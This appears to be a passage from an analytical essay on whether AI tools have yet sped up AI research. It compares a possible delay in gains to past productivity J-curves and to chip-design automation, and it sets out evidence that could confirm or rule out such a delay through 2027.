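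Economists disagree about whether the upward part of the J-curve has started. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Brynjolfsson thought the rise was already visible. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment company Apollo, saw no sign of AI in the data on jobs, productivity or inflation, and was unsure whether a J-curve would explain this. In May, Fortune (2026) described work by Federal Reserve researchers who found strong growth in labour productivity but modest growth in TFP. The same pattern appeared in the mid-1990s, several years before the full benefits of the internet.

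Light use of AI explains much of the weak aggregate effect without a J-curve. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites an estimate that 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier, but that only about 13% of working-age adults used it every day.

If light use is the reason, productivity should rise first in the industries that use AI most, and in one of them it has. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that productivity in that sector, which includes software publishing, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. But some of that growth may come from selling AI rather than using it. Carollo and colleagues note that companies that make AI models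 now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. A company whose revenue grows several times faster than its staff raises the sector's output per hour, even if programmers elsewhere work no faster.

### Better tools and harder chips

Chip design is a closer precedent because it is a form of research. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and engineers drew much of its layout by hand. Over the next two decades, software took over drawing the layout, simulating the circuit before manufacture and, from the late 1980s, turning a written description of what a chip should do into a working network of logic gates. Engineers used each generation of computers to design the next, so the industry had a feedback loop like the one people now expect in AI.

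In the late 1990s the American chip industry estimated that the number of transistors on a chip was growing about 58% a year, while each designer's output was growing about 21% a year. At those rates, a designer's output would rise almost sevenfold in a decade, but a chip would have nearly a hundred times as many transistors, so a design team would have to be about 14 times as large. Companies avoided part of that increase by reusing finished blocks of circuitry across chips.

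Transistor counts doubled at about the same pace before and after the new software, so the trend alone would have suggested that the tools made no difference. But the pace would almost certainly have slowed without the software, since even with it the industry needed 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to maintain that pace, by Bloom and colleagues' count.

A benefit can also be offset rather than delayed. In the factory case, the benefit was large but came late. In the chip case, it came on time, but harder problems fully offset it and no surge followed. Anyone who thinks AI assistance matters despite a flat trend has to decide which case applies, because only the factory case implies a later acceleration.

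### How long the delay should be at an AI lab

Electric motors took decades to raise productivity, largely because factories lasted for decades. AI labs replace their main product within months. In 2026, Anthropic released a model better than all its previous ones roughly every 50 to 60 days. Labs get their own tools before their customers do, and the people who build the tools can reorganise their own work without waiting for a supplier. Labs should therefore benefit from better AI tools within months rather than decades.

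Some of the adjustment will take longer. Researchers who can test three times as many ideas need more chips, and new data centres take time to build, so a shortage of research compute could hold labs back as a lack of cheap electricity held factories back. Labs also still organise much of their work around people. DeepMind's engineers repeatedly guide or contribute to 88% of code changes. They are using AI as early factories used electric motors, with the old system left in place.

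The equivalent of unit drive might be agents that plan, run and interpret experiments without waiting for a person. The comparison is weaker here because manufacturers already had motors that could run a machine reliably, whereas METR judged in October 2026 that models could not yet do major work on the central parts of training without people. If the largest gains depend on better models, reorganising work will not be enough to produce them.

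Even a short delay matters when the tools are improving this quickly. If faster research takes six months to reach a released model, the best models of June 2026 reflect work done around the end of 2025, when Anthropic's engineers were merging about 2.5 times as much code as before 2025. In the simplest version of Kwa's model, that corresponds to a labour uplift of about 1.6. With Greenblatt's values and research compute on its old trend, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast.

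By the same method, the eightfold code output in the second quarter of 2026 means progress about 1.5 times as fast, but the speedup would show up only in models released around the end of the year.

Epoch AI's public scores up to June 2026 cannot rule out a speed-up of 1.2 times. If other leading labs were at about the same stage as Anthropic, a six-month delay would produce the straight line in those scores. The delay argument is therefore reasonable for mid-2026, but it weakens with each later model that stays on the line.

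### What would count against a delay

Like the argument that the effect is too small to see, the delay argument fits any result, because a lack of speedup can always be explained by saying the gains have not arrived yet. The famous examples also make delayed gains look more likely than they are. Economists study computers and electric motors because their gains eventually came, and pay less attention to technologies that spread widely but produced little gain.

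How far a flat trend should change someone's mind depends on how long a delay they expected. Someone might think AI is equally likely to have greatly sped up research or to have barely helped. If they expected a long delay, they might give a large speed-up only a 30% chance of being visible by now, and a flat trend would lower their belief in it from 50% to 41%. If they expected a short delay and put that chance at 90%, the same trend would lower their belief to 9%. A longer expected delay weakens the evidence against a large speed-up, but it never makes a flat trend evidence for one.

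People who rely on the argument should therefore say in advance how long the delay will be. DeepMind's share of code changes with heavy AI involvement reached 91% in September 2026. If that work takes six months to reach released models, its effect would start to show in March 2027. Assuming the lab would otherwise gain 14 ECI points a year, the recent pace of the best public models, doubling that pace would put its best model about 10 points above the old trend by the end of 2027. If the lab's scores stayed on the old trend through 2027, that would be strong evidence against a large effect with a six-month delay, but weak evidence against a modest one.

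If METR's finding at Anthropic is correct, it also makes long delays at other labs harder to defend, because Anthropic's faster pace began in the same year that coding agents spread through the labs. A rival with similarly good tools and enough chips could not plausibly need five years to speed up.

If the effect is delayed, signs of it should also appear inside a lab before the capability index moves, just as gains from computers appeared in manufacturing before they appeared in the national figures. Researchers should be finishing more experiments, and a training recipe should need less compute than the previous year's at a matching size. The teams that use agents most should improve first. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI have nearly levelled off, which is mild evidence against a delay. If such measures stayed flat over several generations of models, a delay would no longer be a good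 explanation. If they rose for years while the capability index stayed on its straight-line trend, the better comparison would be with chip design, where the tools worked but the problems got harder.
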